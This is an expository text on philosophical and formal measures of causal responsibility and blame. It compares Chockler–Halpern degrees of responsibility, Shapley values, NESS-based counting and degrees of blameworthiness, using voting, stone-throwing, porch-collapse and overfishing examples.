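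Her degree of blame also depends on which epistemic state is used. If she expects the measure to fail (p = 0.1) although her colleagues' record supports p = 0.9, her degree of blame is 0.0016 by her own beliefs and 0.210 by those she should have had. It also changes as she learns about the result. If she starts from p = 0.5 and hears only that the measure passed, her degree of blame rises from 0.401 to 0.401/0.623 = 0.643. It then becomes 1 if she learns that the vote was 6–5, or 1/6 if she learns that it was 11–0.

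The calculation assumes that the votes are independent, which is doubtful for a committee whose members talk to each other. Suppose voter 1 knows that her colleagues all heard the same briefing, and thinks it was equally likely to leave them all at p = 0.1 or all at p = 0.9. Each colleague still has an even chance of voting yes, as in the p = 0.5 case, but voter 1's pivot probability falls from 0.246 to 0.0015, and her degree of blame from 0.401 to 0.106.

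Votes are easy to add up because only the count matters. Finding a degree of blame generally means finding a degree of responsibility in every situation the agent considers possible, and each of these may take a long search. Chockler and Halpern point out that the searches can run in parallel because none depends on another's result. Under the original HP definition, the problem is easier if every variable has only two values, but *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) proves that this advantage disappears under a later version of the definition.

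### Blame when a vote almost certainly won't matter

At p = 0.9, voter 1 has about one chance in 670 of deciding the outcome, yet her degree of blame is 0.210. The degree of blame is much larger because it includes every result in which the measure passes, discounted for spare votes, while the pivot probability includes only the 6–5 result. The discount lowers the degree of blame much less than the rarity of close votes lowers the pivot probability. Results of 9–2, 10–1 and 11–0 account for 0.184 of the 0.210, and the 6–5 result for 0.0015. With eleven voters, the degree of responsibility for a measure that passes is never below 1/6, so the degree of blame is always at least a sixth of the chance that it passes.

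The gap widens quickly as the group grows. With 101 voters and p = 0.9, the degree of blame is about 0.025, while the pivot probability is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴.

We have good reason to want a measure that behaves like this. Suppose all eleven members think that each colleague will vote yes with probability 0.9, and all eleven vote yes. Their pivot probabilities add up to only 0.016, although together they have passed a harmful proposal that they could have stopped. If blame equalled pivot probability, all eleven would be almost completely excused, each by her confidence that the others would do wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call a similar result for groups "somewhat disconcerting", and suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measures could help divide a group's blame among its members.

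The pivot probability is also the same for p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, since a 5–5 split among the other ten is equally unlikely in both cases. But a voter in the first case expects the measure to fail, while a voter in the second expects to help pass it. The second voter's degree of blame for its passing is more than a hundred times the first's, which seems right if blame depends on expecting to take part in causing a harm.

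A voter's degree of blame is the wrong number for deciding how to vote, though. Suppose the measure will cost outsiders £600,000, and the chair offers to reduce this by £5,000 if voter 1 supports it. At p = 0.9, her vote adds about £900 to the outsiders' expected loss, because it may be the vote that passes the measure. The concession saves them almost £5,000, so they are about £4,100 better off on average if she votes yes. If she multiplied the loss by her degree of blame instead, she would count about £126,000 against voting yes and refuse a deal that helps the people she is worried about.

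A harder objection is that the definition uses voter 1's beliefs to weight the situations that might be actual, but not the changes that would make her pivotal. At p = 1, she is certain that all her colleagues will vote yes, but her blame of 1/6 comes from supposing that five of them vote no. A colleague who might easily have voted no counts as one change, and so does a colleague who never would have. Someone who thinks blame should depend on the agent's beliefs at every step will find this inconsistent. A defender can reply that the changes are part of the test of causation, which doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, and that beliefs matter only afterwards. That is consistent, but it means the case for blaming voter 1 at p = 1 depends entirely on the case for counting her vote as a cause.

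The exact figure is also somewhat arbitrary. Halpern calls the 1/(k+1) formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions Denis Hilton's suggestion that responsibility might instead halve with each change needed, giving 1/2ᵏ. At p = 0.9 this would reduce voter 1's degree of blame from 0.210 to 0.081. That is still more than fifty times her pivot probability, so the gap between blame and pivot probability does not depend on the original formula. But conclusions should not depend much on whether the degree of blame is 0.2 or 0.1.

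### What else the agent could have done

Like the degree of responsibility, the degree of blame doesn't take into account whether the agent could realistically have acted differently, or what he would have suffered for it. A marksman who volunteered for the firing squad and one whose officers would have shot him for refusing both have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that he knows will kill one patient in ten. If a harmless drug would have worked just as well, he has behaved terribly. If the only alternative was to leave the patient in severe pain for life, and the patient knew the risk and accepted it, he may have done nothing wrong. His degree of blame for the death is 1/10 in both cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate measure, the *degree of blameworthiness*, compares what the agent did with the other acts available and takes their costs into account.

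## Two stones thrown at one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle, and both aim perfectly. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters the bottle. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. This example of preemption comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Neither throw was pivotal, because either one alone would have broken the bottle.

Either stone alone would have broken the bottle, so Suzy and Billy are like two committee members who both vote for a measure that needs only one vote. But both votes count towards the result in the same way, while only Suzy's stone hit and broke the bottle. The degree of responsibility reflects this difference only if the model has the right variables.

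### Three variables

Let ST be 1 if Suzy throws, BT be 1 if Billy throws, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The simplest model has one equation for the bottle:

BS = max(ST, BT).

This equation has the same form as the one for the forest fire in which either source is enough. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only if Suzy threw. Suzy is therefore one change away from being pivotal, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2. By the same reasoning, Billy's is 1/2.

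That seems wrong for Billy, but Halpern points out that the model fits equally well a story in which both stones hit the bottle at the same instant. In that story, 1/2 each is reasonable. A quick way to separate the two stories is to give BS three values: 0 if the bottle survives, 1 if Suzy's stone breaks it and 2 if Billy's does. Suzy's throw is then a cause of BS = 1 and Billy's is not. Halpern says this "borders on cheating", because the modeller must decide who broke the bottle before writing the equation.

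### Which stone hit

Halpern and Pearl instead add a variable for each stone. SH is 1 if Suzy's stone hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's stone hits it while it is still intact. The equations are

- SH = ST,
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise BH = 0,
- BS = max(SH, BH).

When both throw, SH is 1, BH is 0 and the bottle shatters.

Billy's throw matters only if Suzy doesn't throw. In that contingency the bottle breaks if Billy throws and survives if he doesn't, so his throw passes part (a) of AC2. It fails part (b), which requires the bottle to still break when variables on the route from his throw return to their actual values. BH was actually 0, and if we return it to 0 while Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, no stone hits the bottle and it survives. Making BH part of the contingency doesn't help, because Billy's throw affects the bottle only through BH and makes no difference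 once BH is fixed. His throw is therefore not a cause, and his degree of responsibility is 0.

Suzy is pivotal in two contingencies. In the first, Billy does not throw, which takes one change. In the second, Billy throws as he actually did, and we hold BH at its actual value of 0. The bottle then breaks if Suzy throws, but if she doesn't, neither stone hits and the bottle survives. This second contingency requires no changes to what actually happened, so k is 0 and Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1.

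The modified definition also relies on the second contingency, since it lets one hold variables only at their actual values. *Causality Without Causal Models*, a 2025 paper that generalises that definition, notes that one cannot hold SH at 0 in the same way, because Suzy's stone did hit.

Halpern compares variables like BH to evidence in court. A lawyer who wants to prove that A's shot, not B's, killed the victim might show that the bullet entered from the left.

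### A perfect throw that misses

Suzy's degree of 1 depends on a strange contingency in which Billy throws, Suzy's stone is not there to break the bottle first, and his perfectly aimed stone still fails to hit. Chockler and Halpern suggest that a modeller may not want to count this contingency as *allowable*. Without it, Suzy becomes pivotal only if Billy does not throw, so her degree falls to 1/2. Billy's stays at 0 because, under the original definition, ruling out contingencies cannot turn a non-cause into a cause.

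This explains why the introduction to their 2004 paper gives Suzy 1/2, while the later worked example gives her 1 or 1/2. The introduction covers only the contingency in which Billy does not throw. The formal definition uses the smallest number of changes, and holding BH at 0 requires none. So 1/2 is correct for the refined model only if the modeller rules out the possibility that Billy misses.

A degree of 1 for Suzy can be defended because her stone alone broke the bottle. A degree of 1/2 can be defended because the bottle would have broken even if she had changed her mind, which fits the idea that the degree measures how secure the outcome was. But Billy, who made the outcome secure, gets 0, while the extra voters who made the result secure in the 11–0 election get the same 1/6 as everyone else.

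Ruling out the miss has a worse effect under the modified definition. That definition does not let us suppose that Billy didn't throw, so Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself. The two throws together are still a cause, since the bottle would survive if neither happened. If we give degrees to parts of causes, as we did for the 11–0 vote, Suzy and Billy are back at 1/2 each, so a restriction meant to make the contingencies more realistic has removed the difference between them.

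Suzy's degree of responsibility can be 1/2 and Billy's 0 without ruling out any contingencies. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which studies groups of agents who each see only part of their situation, describes a version of the degree that counts every variable in the cause and in the contingency, even those that keep their actual values. Suzy's throw and BH make two, so her degree is 1/2. This seems a better solution because it doesn't require deciding whether Billy's miss is too abnormal to consider.

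### Suzy's blame before she throws

Suzy may not know what Billy will do. Chockler and Halpern suppose that she considers four situations equally likely. They also let Billy throw extra hard, in which case the two stones arrive together. Her degree of responsibility in each situation is as follows:

| Situation | Billy's miss allowed | Billy's miss ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Billy has already broken the bottle | 0 | 0 |
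| Both stones hit together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Suzy's stone hits first | 1 | 1/2 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 1 |

Averaging each column gives her degree of blame, which is 5/8 if the miss is allowed and 1/2 if it is not. Her pivot probability is only 1/4, because her throw alone determines whether the bottle breaks only when Billy does not throw. If she sees that the bottle is intact before she throws, the first situation is ruled out and her blame rises to 5/6 or 2/3, respectively.

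Billy can be to blame even though his degree of responsibility is 0. Suppose he and Suzy both throw, and each thinks that either stone is equally likely to arrive first. (The timing must be a background variable, like the live round in the firing squad.) If we allow the miss, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 if their own stone arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, so each has a degree of blame of 1/2. Equal blame makes sense for the same reason as in the firing squad. Chockler and Halpern say that standard legal practice would probably hold Billy partly responsible even though Suzy's stone hit first. Billy's degree of blame might explain that judgment, which his degree of responsibility cannot.

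### How a modeller can clear the arsonist

The main objection to the measure is that its result depends heavily on the model. Adding SH and BH lowered Billy's responsibility from 1/2 to 0. Those variables describe something that physically happened, but a modeller can add variables that have the same effect when nothing in the story supports them.

In Halpern's forest fire example, lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either is enough to burn the forest. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for whether the match alone started the fire. It is 1 if the match falls and lightning does not strike, and the forest burns if lightning strikes or this variable is 1. The equations now work like those for the stones, with the lightning in Suzy's place and the match in Billy's. The lightning's degree of responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1 and the arsonist's falls from 1/2 to 0, although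 we have not assumed that the lightning came first. Halpern calls this a feature, because the model's structure shows that we care only about whether the fire was due to lightning. That is a poor defence if we want to know how responsible the arsonist is, because what the modeller cares about should not clear him.

Hall made a similar complaint with an abstract example, which Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, turns into a story about an opinion poll. Alice reports that Betty prefers the Democrats, and David reports that Edward does too. David's report doesn't cause the pollsters to record Betty as a Democrat. If we replace the variable for Alice's report with one for whether the two reports agree, Betty's recorded preference still follows from the variables in the model, since it matches David's report if the reports agree and is the opposite if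 they don't. But if we hold the agreement fixed and change David's report, Betty's recorded preference changes, so David's report is a cause of it in the new model.

Hall called this result "plainly silly", and said it was no less so if causal claims are relative to a model. Halpern agrees that it is silly if Alice spoke to Betty. But in a different story, nobody speaks to Betty, and the pollsters learn from an acquaintance only that she and Edward have the same preference. They then need David's report to work out Betty's preference, so the report is a cause. This reply is stronger than Halpern's defence of the fire model, because who spoke to whom determines which model is right.

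### Can more detail keep changing the answer?

Even if everyone agrees on a model, someone may later add detail that changes whether a choice counts as a cause. Michael Strevens and Frederick Eberhardt raised this problem for the philosopher James Woodward's definitions of causation. Halpern shows that the problem can be worse for the HP definition. He proves that a choice can alternate indefinitely between being a cause and not being one as the modeller adds variables, even if the additions leave the effects of every intervention on the old variables unchanged, as adding SH and BH does in the stone-throwing model.

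His construction starts with two unrelated variables, A and B, which are both 1. He adds a variable X, which is normally 1, and lets B be 0 if both A and X are 0. B now depends on A in the contingency where X is 0, so A = 1 has become a cause of B = 1. Another variable can cancel this effect, a third can restore it, and so on.

Halpern finds the result "disconcerting" but does not think it matters much in practice. He argues that if a variable made a difference in ordinary circumstances, we would probably have noticed it already. He proves that if it is abnormal for the new variables to depart from their equations, adding them cannot make a single choice a cause if it was not one before. Adding them can still make a cause no longer count as one, as happened with Billy's throw.

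The same reasoning implies that, under this assumption, added detail can lower a choice's degree of responsibility but never raise it. Suzy's degree can't rise from 1/2 to 1, because that would require BH to be 0 when its equation makes it 1. This is another reason to prefer 1/2, but Halpern admits that the assumption is strong.

### Who decides what is normal

Sometimes the equations alone cannot determine responsibility. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Either the absence of poison or the antidote is enough for survival, so the equation is the same as in the three-variable model of the stones. The bodyguard's act therefore gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2, though most people would say that it did not save anyone. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher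 Hitchcock avoid this result by ruling out the contingency in which the assassin uses the poison, because poisoning coffee is abnormal.

One can also add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. Its actual value is 0, so the bodyguard fails AC2(b) just as Billy does. According to Halpern, Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer use this and other examples to argue that causation doesn't need normality. Halpern thinks the extra variable is arguably the better solution here, but that normality helps in other cases and matches how people judge causes. He also notes that nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace normality.

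Normality is especially useful for failures to act. Suppose Billy is ill in a hospital with 100 doctors, and the doctor assigned to him forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so if the model includes them all, each is pivotal and has degree of responsibility 1 for his still being ill. If it is abnormal for doctors to treat patients assigned to someone else, only Billy's own doctor is a cause.

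Halpern admits that this may give the modeller "too much flexibility". A modeller can deny that any given event was a cause by ranking every contingency that would show it to be one as less normal than what happened. If the modeller ranks every world in which Suzy does not throw as less normal, even she gets 0.

He answers that psychologists have studied what people treat as normal, and that the law often sets the standard. If a seat belt falls short of the legal standard and breaks in a crash, a court could judge it a cause of the passenger's death. If it meets the standard and breaks under extreme force, the court would blame the circumstances of the crash. Contracts set norms for the people who sign them, and in tort law the standard is often how a reasonable person would have acted. These standards limit the modeller's freedom in court. But they already include a judgement about who behaved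 properly, so a degree of responsibility that depends on them is not independent evidence of who did wrong.

Halpern's general reply is that people who disagree about a cause should argue about the model. This works well for the bottle, where the question is whether Billy's stone hit. He reports that a model that tracks the bottle from moment to moment gives the same result, so the answer does not depend on using SH and BH. Halpern accepts that the choice of variables "can be abused", and advises modellers to include the mechanism, particularly when there is more than one. Under that advice, the fire model should have variables for lightning alone, the match alone and both together, which makes the arsonist a cause again. But the advice is only a rule of thumb, and he agrees that building a good model is more an art than a science.

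More recent work still requires these choices. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several newer definitions of causation, including Beckers's versions of the NESS test and his 2025 extension to models whose equations allow more than one result. The framework uses Halpern's modified definition, with one explicit list of variables that may be causes and another of variables that may be held fixed. These lists make the modeller's choices easier to see and dispute, but the choices still affect the answer. If BH is not on the second list, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself.

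## Blocks of votes and loads of unequal weight

All the voters so far have had one vote each. Halpern also considers an election between Mr B and Mr G in which voter 1 controls a block of eight votes and voter 2 controls a block of three. Both support Mr B, who again wins 11–0, but this time voter 1 could have defeated him alone.

Suppose each voter must give his whole block to one candidate. If voter 1 switches, Mr G wins 8–3, so voter 1 is pivotal and his degree of responsibility is 1. Whichever candidate gets voter 1's eight votes wins, so voter 2 can never be pivotal. His vote is not a cause, and his degree of responsibility is 0. Halpern compares these voters to states in the US Electoral College, where only Nebraska and Maine can split their votes.

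Now suppose the rules allow voters to split their blocks, although neither voter does. Each voter's variable is the number of votes he gives Mr B, from 0 to 8 for voter 1 and from 0 to 3 for voter 2. Voter 1 still has degree 1. If he had split his block 4–4, Mr B would have won 7–4 with voter 2's support and lost 4–7 without it. Voter 2 is therefore one change away from being pivotal, and his degree rises from 0 to 1/2.

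Voter 2's degree of responsibility would still be 1/2 if voter 2 had a single vote and voter 1 had 1,000. Voter 1 would have to move 500 votes to make voter 2 pivotal, but the definition counts this as one change because a single variable represents all of voter 1's votes. Voter 2 would have three times the degree of responsibility of a voter in the ordinary 11–0 election, who gets 1/6.

The 2015 modified definition avoids this result. Voter 2 makes no difference when voter 1's eight votes are held fixed. The two voters' votes together are not a cause either, because voter 1 could have defeated Mr B alone, making voter 2's vote superfluous. So voter 2 gets 0 whether or not the rules allow splitting. That seems right for one vote beside 1,000, but a voter with five votes beside a voter with six would also get 0.

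### Weights, halving and counting

Another way to lower voter 2's degree is to give each variable a weight, such as the number of votes it controls. Halpern suggests the formula

1/(1 + the total weight of the variables that must change).

Voter 2 needs a change in a variable of weight 8, so he gets 1/9. Chockler and Halpern had earlier proposed a different formula,

wt(X)/(wt(W) + wt(X)),

where wt(X) is the weight of the choice itself and wt(W) is the weight of the lightest contingency that makes it pivotal. This gives voter 2 a degree of 3/(8 + 3) = 3/11. It has the advantage of using voter 2's own weight. Under Halpern's formula he would get 1/9 beside a block of eight whether he had three votes or one.

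Chockler and Halpern say that their formula agrees with the original definition when every weight is 1. That is true only if wt(W) leaves out variables that keep their actual values. If wt(W) includes them, Suzy's degree of responsibility for breaking the bottle falls from 1 to 1/2, as it does under the 2022 version that counts unchanged variables.

Replacing 1/(k+1) with 1/2ᵏ does not help voter 2, because he needs one change and both formulas give 1/2 when k is 1. The formulas first differ when k is 2.

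Halpern's last suggestion is to count how many different changes would make a voter pivotal, which requires no weights. Voter 1 could have given Mr B any number of votes from 0 to 7 instead of 8. Voter 2 is pivotal if that number is 3, 4 or 5, so his degree is 3/8. Voter 1's degree is still 1, because he remains pivotal however voter 2 votes. The rules give voter 2 the following degrees when the blocks can be split:

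| Rule | 3 votes beside 8 | 1 vote beside 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(k+1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2ᵏ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/(1 + weight of what must change) | 1/9 | 1/1,001 |
| wt(X)/(wt(W) + wt(X)) | 3/11 | 1/1,001 |
| Share of changes that make him pivotal | 3/8 | 1/1,000 |

The counting rule works well here. When the total number of votes is odd, it gives the voter with the smaller block a degree of responsibility equal to the ratio of his block to the larger one, and the modeller doesn't have to choose any weights. Halpern also cites experimental evidence that people consider how many ways there are to reach a pivotal situation. But he says that he has not explored what the rule implies, and it is hard to extend to more voters. In the election with eleven single votes, the other ten people could have voted in 1,023 ways other than the way they did. After an 11–0 vote, voter 1 would have been pivotal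 in 252 of these, so her degree of responsibility is 0.246. After a 6–5 vote, it is 251 out of 1,023, or 0.245. The obvious extension therefore almost removes the difference between a lopsided election and a close one, which degrees were introduced to capture.

Halpern also doubts that weights capture all our intuitions. In his counterexample, voters 1 and 2, one with eight votes and the other with three, elect Mr B by 11–10 over Mr G, who gets his ten votes from a third voter. Either could have defeated Mr B by switching, and Halpern thinks many people would give both a degree of responsibility of 1. This is a good argument against making responsibility proportional to votes, but not against either weighted formula. Both formulas also give 1 here, whatever the weights, because no other variable has to change.

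### An overloaded porch

Chockler and Halpern introduced weights for a different example. Two people dump garbage on the same porch, which can hold up to 999 pounds. The first load weighs 900 pounds and the second weighs 100, so the porch collapses. In their 2003 preprint, Chockler and Halpern say each person has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although intuitively the one who dumped 900 pounds should bear more. The 2004 journal article repeats the passage, including the 1/2.

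But their own definition gives 1, not 1/2. The two loads together weigh 1,000 pounds, one pound more than the porch can bear, so it would have held if either person had dumped nothing. Both people are therefore pivotal and k is 0, as in the forest that burns only if both arsonists drop a match. Weights do not produce the difference Chockler and Halpern wanted either. Since nothing else has to change, wt(W) is 0, and the formula gives wt(X)/wt(X) = 1 for both people.

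The example works if the porch can bear only 99 pounds. Either load alone would then bring it down, so each person becomes pivotal only if the other dumps nothing, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. With pounds as weights, the person who dumped 900 pounds gets 900/(100 + 900) = 0.9 and the other gets 100/(900 + 100) = 0.1.

Halpern's later formula gives less sensible numbers here because they depend on the unit of weight. The degrees of responsibility are 1/101 and 1/901 (about 0.01 and 0.001) when the loads are measured in pounds, but 1/2 and 1/10 when they are measured in hundreds of pounds. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives 0.9 and 0.1 in any unit, so it is better for physical quantities.

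If the limit is 500 pounds, the loads behave like the blocks of eight and three votes. The 900 pounds are enough alone and the 100 pounds are not, so the person who dumped 900 has degree 1. The second person gets 0 if the first person's only alternative to dumping 900 pounds was dumping none. If the first person could also have dumped 450 pounds, the second person's 100 pounds would then have been decisive, and the second person gets 1/2 without weights or 0.1 with them.

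It is debatable whether responsibilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are better than 1/2 each when the porch's limit is 99 pounds. The person who dumped 100 pounds did enough to destroy it, and the other person's additional 800 pounds made no difference to whether it collapsed. The case for unequal responsibility seems stronger when the limit is 999 pounds, because the collapse then required everything that both people dumped, and one of them supplied nine-tenths of it. However, the weighted formula makes them equally responsible in that case.

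### The Shapley value

The thought that someone who supplied nine-tenths of the load should bear nine-tenths of the responsibility is about shares of a total, which degrees of responsibility are not. The *Shapley value*, which Halpern and Gilboa hoped to use for a new definition, does divide a total. Imagine that the members of a committee join the supporters of a measure one at a time, in random order. At some point there are enough of them to pass it, and the member whose arrival made the difference gets all the credit for that order. A member's Shapley value is the fraction of all orders in which this happens to him. For member i of a group of n, it is

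φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of other members, |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is 1 if S can pass the measure without anyone else's help and 0 if not. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

On the eleven-member committee, the sixth person to join is always decisive. Each member is equally likely to come sixth, so each has a Shapley value of 1/11. When two voters hold unsplittable blocks of eight and three votes, voter 1, who holds the eight, is decisive whether he joins first or second. The Shapley values are therefore 1 and 0, the same as the degrees of responsibility.

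The advantage of the Shapley value is that the shares add up to one. If the committee's measure passes 11–0 and causes a loss of £600,000, each member pays the victims about £54,500. The victims receive £600,000 in total, rather than the £1.1 million they would receive if payments were based on degrees of responsibility.

In its plain form, however, the Shapley value depends only on the voting rule, not on how people voted. After a 6–5 vote, all eleven members get 1/11, including the five who opposed the measure. In the election with blocks of eight, three and ten votes, any two voters have a majority, so each gets 1/3. By this measure, the man who voted for Mr G is as responsible for Mr B's victory as the people who elected him.

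The obvious repair is to include only the people who voted for the outcome. The six supporters in a 6–5 vote then get 1/6 each, and the holders of eight and three votes get 1/2 each for defeating the holder of ten. A voter who elects Mr B by 1–0 gets 1, and each of a hundred who elect him by 100–99 gets 1/100. The degree of responsibility could not distinguish the lone voter from one of the hundred. The voter who protested that he was not the only one was asking for this distinction.

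The shares don't show who could have prevented the outcome. Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters’ Responsibility*, compare two committees of three, each of which passes a measure unanimously. One needs two votes and the other needs all three. By symmetry, every voter on both committees bears a third of the total responsibility. But on the committee that needs all three votes, each voter could have blocked the measure, and Felsenthal and Machover think each is clearly more responsible for its passing. The degree of responsibility fits this judgment, since it is 1 for these voters and 1/2 for those on the other committee.

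The Shapley value doesn't automatically solve the porch problem either. If the group's members are the two people, each gets 1/2 whether the limit is 999 or 99 pounds. To get 0.9 and 0.1, the modeller has to divide the garbage into ten 100-pound bags and treat each bag as a member. Each bag then gets 1/10 at either limit, so the person who dumped nine gets 0.9. Unlike the weighted formula, this matches the intuition about the 999-pound porch. But the modeller still has to decide which units are appropriate, because the same method would divide the blocks of eight and three into single votes and give voter 2 a share of 3/11, even under rules that prevent his votes from ever mattering.

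### Counting sufficient sets

The main rival to Chockler and Halpern's measure, from Braham and van Hees's *Degrees of Causation* (2009), starts from the NESS test instead of the HP definition. Braham and van Hees object that Chockler and Halpern justify degrees only by saying that we may want to make distinctions that all-or-nothing causation does not allow. Hart and Honoré thought that degrees of causation were real but vague, and that we express them in phrases like "the main cause". Braham and van Hees find this inadequate too, because it does not tell us what would make such a phrase true.

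*How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues 2025) lists Braham and van Hees among the philosophers who claim that causal contributions can be larger or smaller. Braham and van Hees have to answer the objection that a condition either is a cause or is not, just as a woman either is pregnant or is not. They accept that a *specific* contribution has no degrees, because an act either is or is not a necessary element of a particular sufficient set. But one act can be a necessary element of several such sets, and its *overall* contribution depends on how many.

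In their example, three walkers find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree. Two people could lift the trunk, but all three do. Any of the three possible pairs of walkers could have managed it, and each walker belongs to two pairs. Each walker therefore made two of the six specific contributions, or a third of the total. Each walker's degree of responsibility would be 1/2, because their help would have been needed only if one of the others had stood aside.

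For equal contributors like these, counting sets gives the same shares as the Shapley value. When contributions are unequal, the two methods give different results, and the shares from counting also depend on which sets one counts. The *strong* NESS test requires every element of a sufficient set to be necessary for the set's sufficiency, while the *weak* test requires this only of the act in question. The two tests always agree on which acts are causes, but Braham and van Hees argue that the weak test is better for measuring degrees of causation.

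An example from Felsenthal and Machover shows how much this matters. A company has seven shareholders, one with six votes, one with five, and five with one vote each. A proposal needs 11 of the 16 votes, and everyone supports it. Only two groups have enough votes to pass it but would fall short if any member left. One contains the two largest shareholders, and the other the largest and all five small ones. The strong test therefore gives the shareholder with five votes one contribution, the same as each shareholder with one vote. The weak test counts all 33 groups that could have passed the proposal. The largest shareholder is necessary to all 33, the second largest to 31, and each small shareholder to one. Dividing by the total of 69 gives the shares in the fourth column below.

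| Shareholder | Degree of responsibility | Share by strong test | Share by weak test | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 votes | 1 | 0.250 | 0.478 | 0.524 |
| 5 votes | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.449 | 0.357 |
| 1 vote (each of five) | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

The degree of responsibility has the same weakness as the strong test. The shareholder with five votes becomes pivotal if one small shareholder switches, and a small shareholder becomes pivotal if the one with five votes switches. Both are one change away from being pivotal, so both get 1/2. The weak test reflects that five votes would be decisive in many more situations than one vote.

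Shares by the weak test correspond to the *normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index*, a standard measure of voting power, and Braham and van Hees's favoured measure is a generalised version of it. Felsenthal and Machover, replying to an earlier draft, showed that a voter's share on this index can fall when he gains votes. Suppose the largest shareholder buys a small shareholder's vote and everyone again supports the proposal. He now casts seven votes for it instead of six, but his share falls from 11/23 (0.478) to 17/36 (0.472).

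Felsenthal and Machover attribute this to treating responsibility as a share of a fixed total. They propose an absolute measure, the number of sufficient groups that need the voter divided by the total number of sufficient groups. The largest shareholder gets 1 both before and after his purchase, because no group can pass the proposal without him. If only actual supporters can belong to the groups, a member of the eleven-person committee gets 1 after a 6–5 vote and 252/1,024, about 0.25, after an 11–0 vote. The measure keeps the difference Chockler and Halpern wanted between the two votes, and it also reflects how often each vote would matter.

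Their diagnosis is only partly right. The Shapley value is also a share of a fixed total, yet the same purchase raises the largest shareholder's value from 11/21 (0.524) to 8/15 (0.533). So shares can add up to one without this paradox. The objection from the two committees of three is more serious, because it applies to any measure that divides one unit of responsibility equally among equal voters.

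Felsenthal and Machover also ask whether the sufficient sets should contain only things that happened. In most cases they clearly should. If Ms Borgia serves Giovanni poisoned mushrooms and harmless wine, his drinking the wine did not help to kill him, although it would have been part of a lethal set if she had poisoned the wine too. They find voting less clear. Suppose a measure passes if a, b and c support it, if a, b and d do, or if a, e and f do. Everyone except f votes yes. Voter e's support could have mattered only if f had also voted yes. Felsenthal and Machover suggest that e's responsibility may depend on whether a no vote is an act like a yes vote or merely the absence of one.

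Braham and van Hees's published test requires every element of the set to have happened, so e gets nothing. The original HP definition gives e a degree of 1/3, because he becomes pivotal once two votes change, f's to yes and b's to no. The 2005 version gives him 0, because it requires the outcome to stay the same when only some of those changes are made, and the measure would not pass if only b switched.

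## Fishermen who together empty a lake

Ten fishermen share a lake whose fish stock will collapse if six or more of them overfish this season. Each is sure that the other nine will overfish, so he sees no point in holding back. All ten overfish, and the next year there is nothing left to catch.

This is a tragedy of the commons, Garrett Hardin's name for cases where each person gains by taking more from a shared resource and everyone loses when it runs out. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) describe 100 fishermen and a lake that any ten of them can ruin. They point out that calling the fishermen's beliefs unacceptable seems unfair, since each predicted exactly what happened. We can judge a doctor's blame by what he would have believed if he had read the warnings about a drug, but better information would not have changed what the fishermen believed.

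### What one fisherman could have changed

The degree of blame ignores what else an agent could have done and what it would have cost him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include both in their *degree of blameworthiness*. Suppose an agent did a when he could have done a′. Let Pr(φ | a) be the probability, by his beliefs before he acted, that a would result in the outcome φ. The difference he thought he could make is

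δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ | a) − Pr(φ | a′)).

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then reduce this difference if a′ would have cost him more than a. If c(a) is the expected cost of a, his degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0))/N.

N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less a high cost excuses the agent. If the agent had several alternatives, each gives a value, and his degree of blameworthiness is the highest of these.

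In one of their examples, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. He did nothing and Tom died. δ is 1, but if N is only slightly larger than the cost of Bob's death, Bob's degree of blameworthiness is close to 0. In another example, six people are certain to die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it lowers the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2 but doesn't help the other five. If pulling it costs nothing, a bystander who doesn't pull it has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth person's death and 0 for each of the others. An agent is therefore blameworthy only for outcomes that he thought he could make less likely.

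Each of the ten fishermen was certain that the stock would collapse whether or not he overfished. So δ is 1 − 1 = 0 for each of them, and his degree of blameworthiness for the collapse is 0 whatever the costs.

Slightly weaker beliefs hardly change this. Suppose a fisherman thinks that each of the other nine will independently overfish with probability 0.9. He makes a difference only if exactly five of them overfish, which has probability 126 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁴ = 0.0074. Ignoring costs, this pivot probability is also his degree of blameworthiness. If he thinks each of the others is equally likely to overfish or hold back, his blameworthiness rises to 0.246. If holding back would cost him £2,000 more than overfishing and N is £10,000, the discount reduces this to 0.197.

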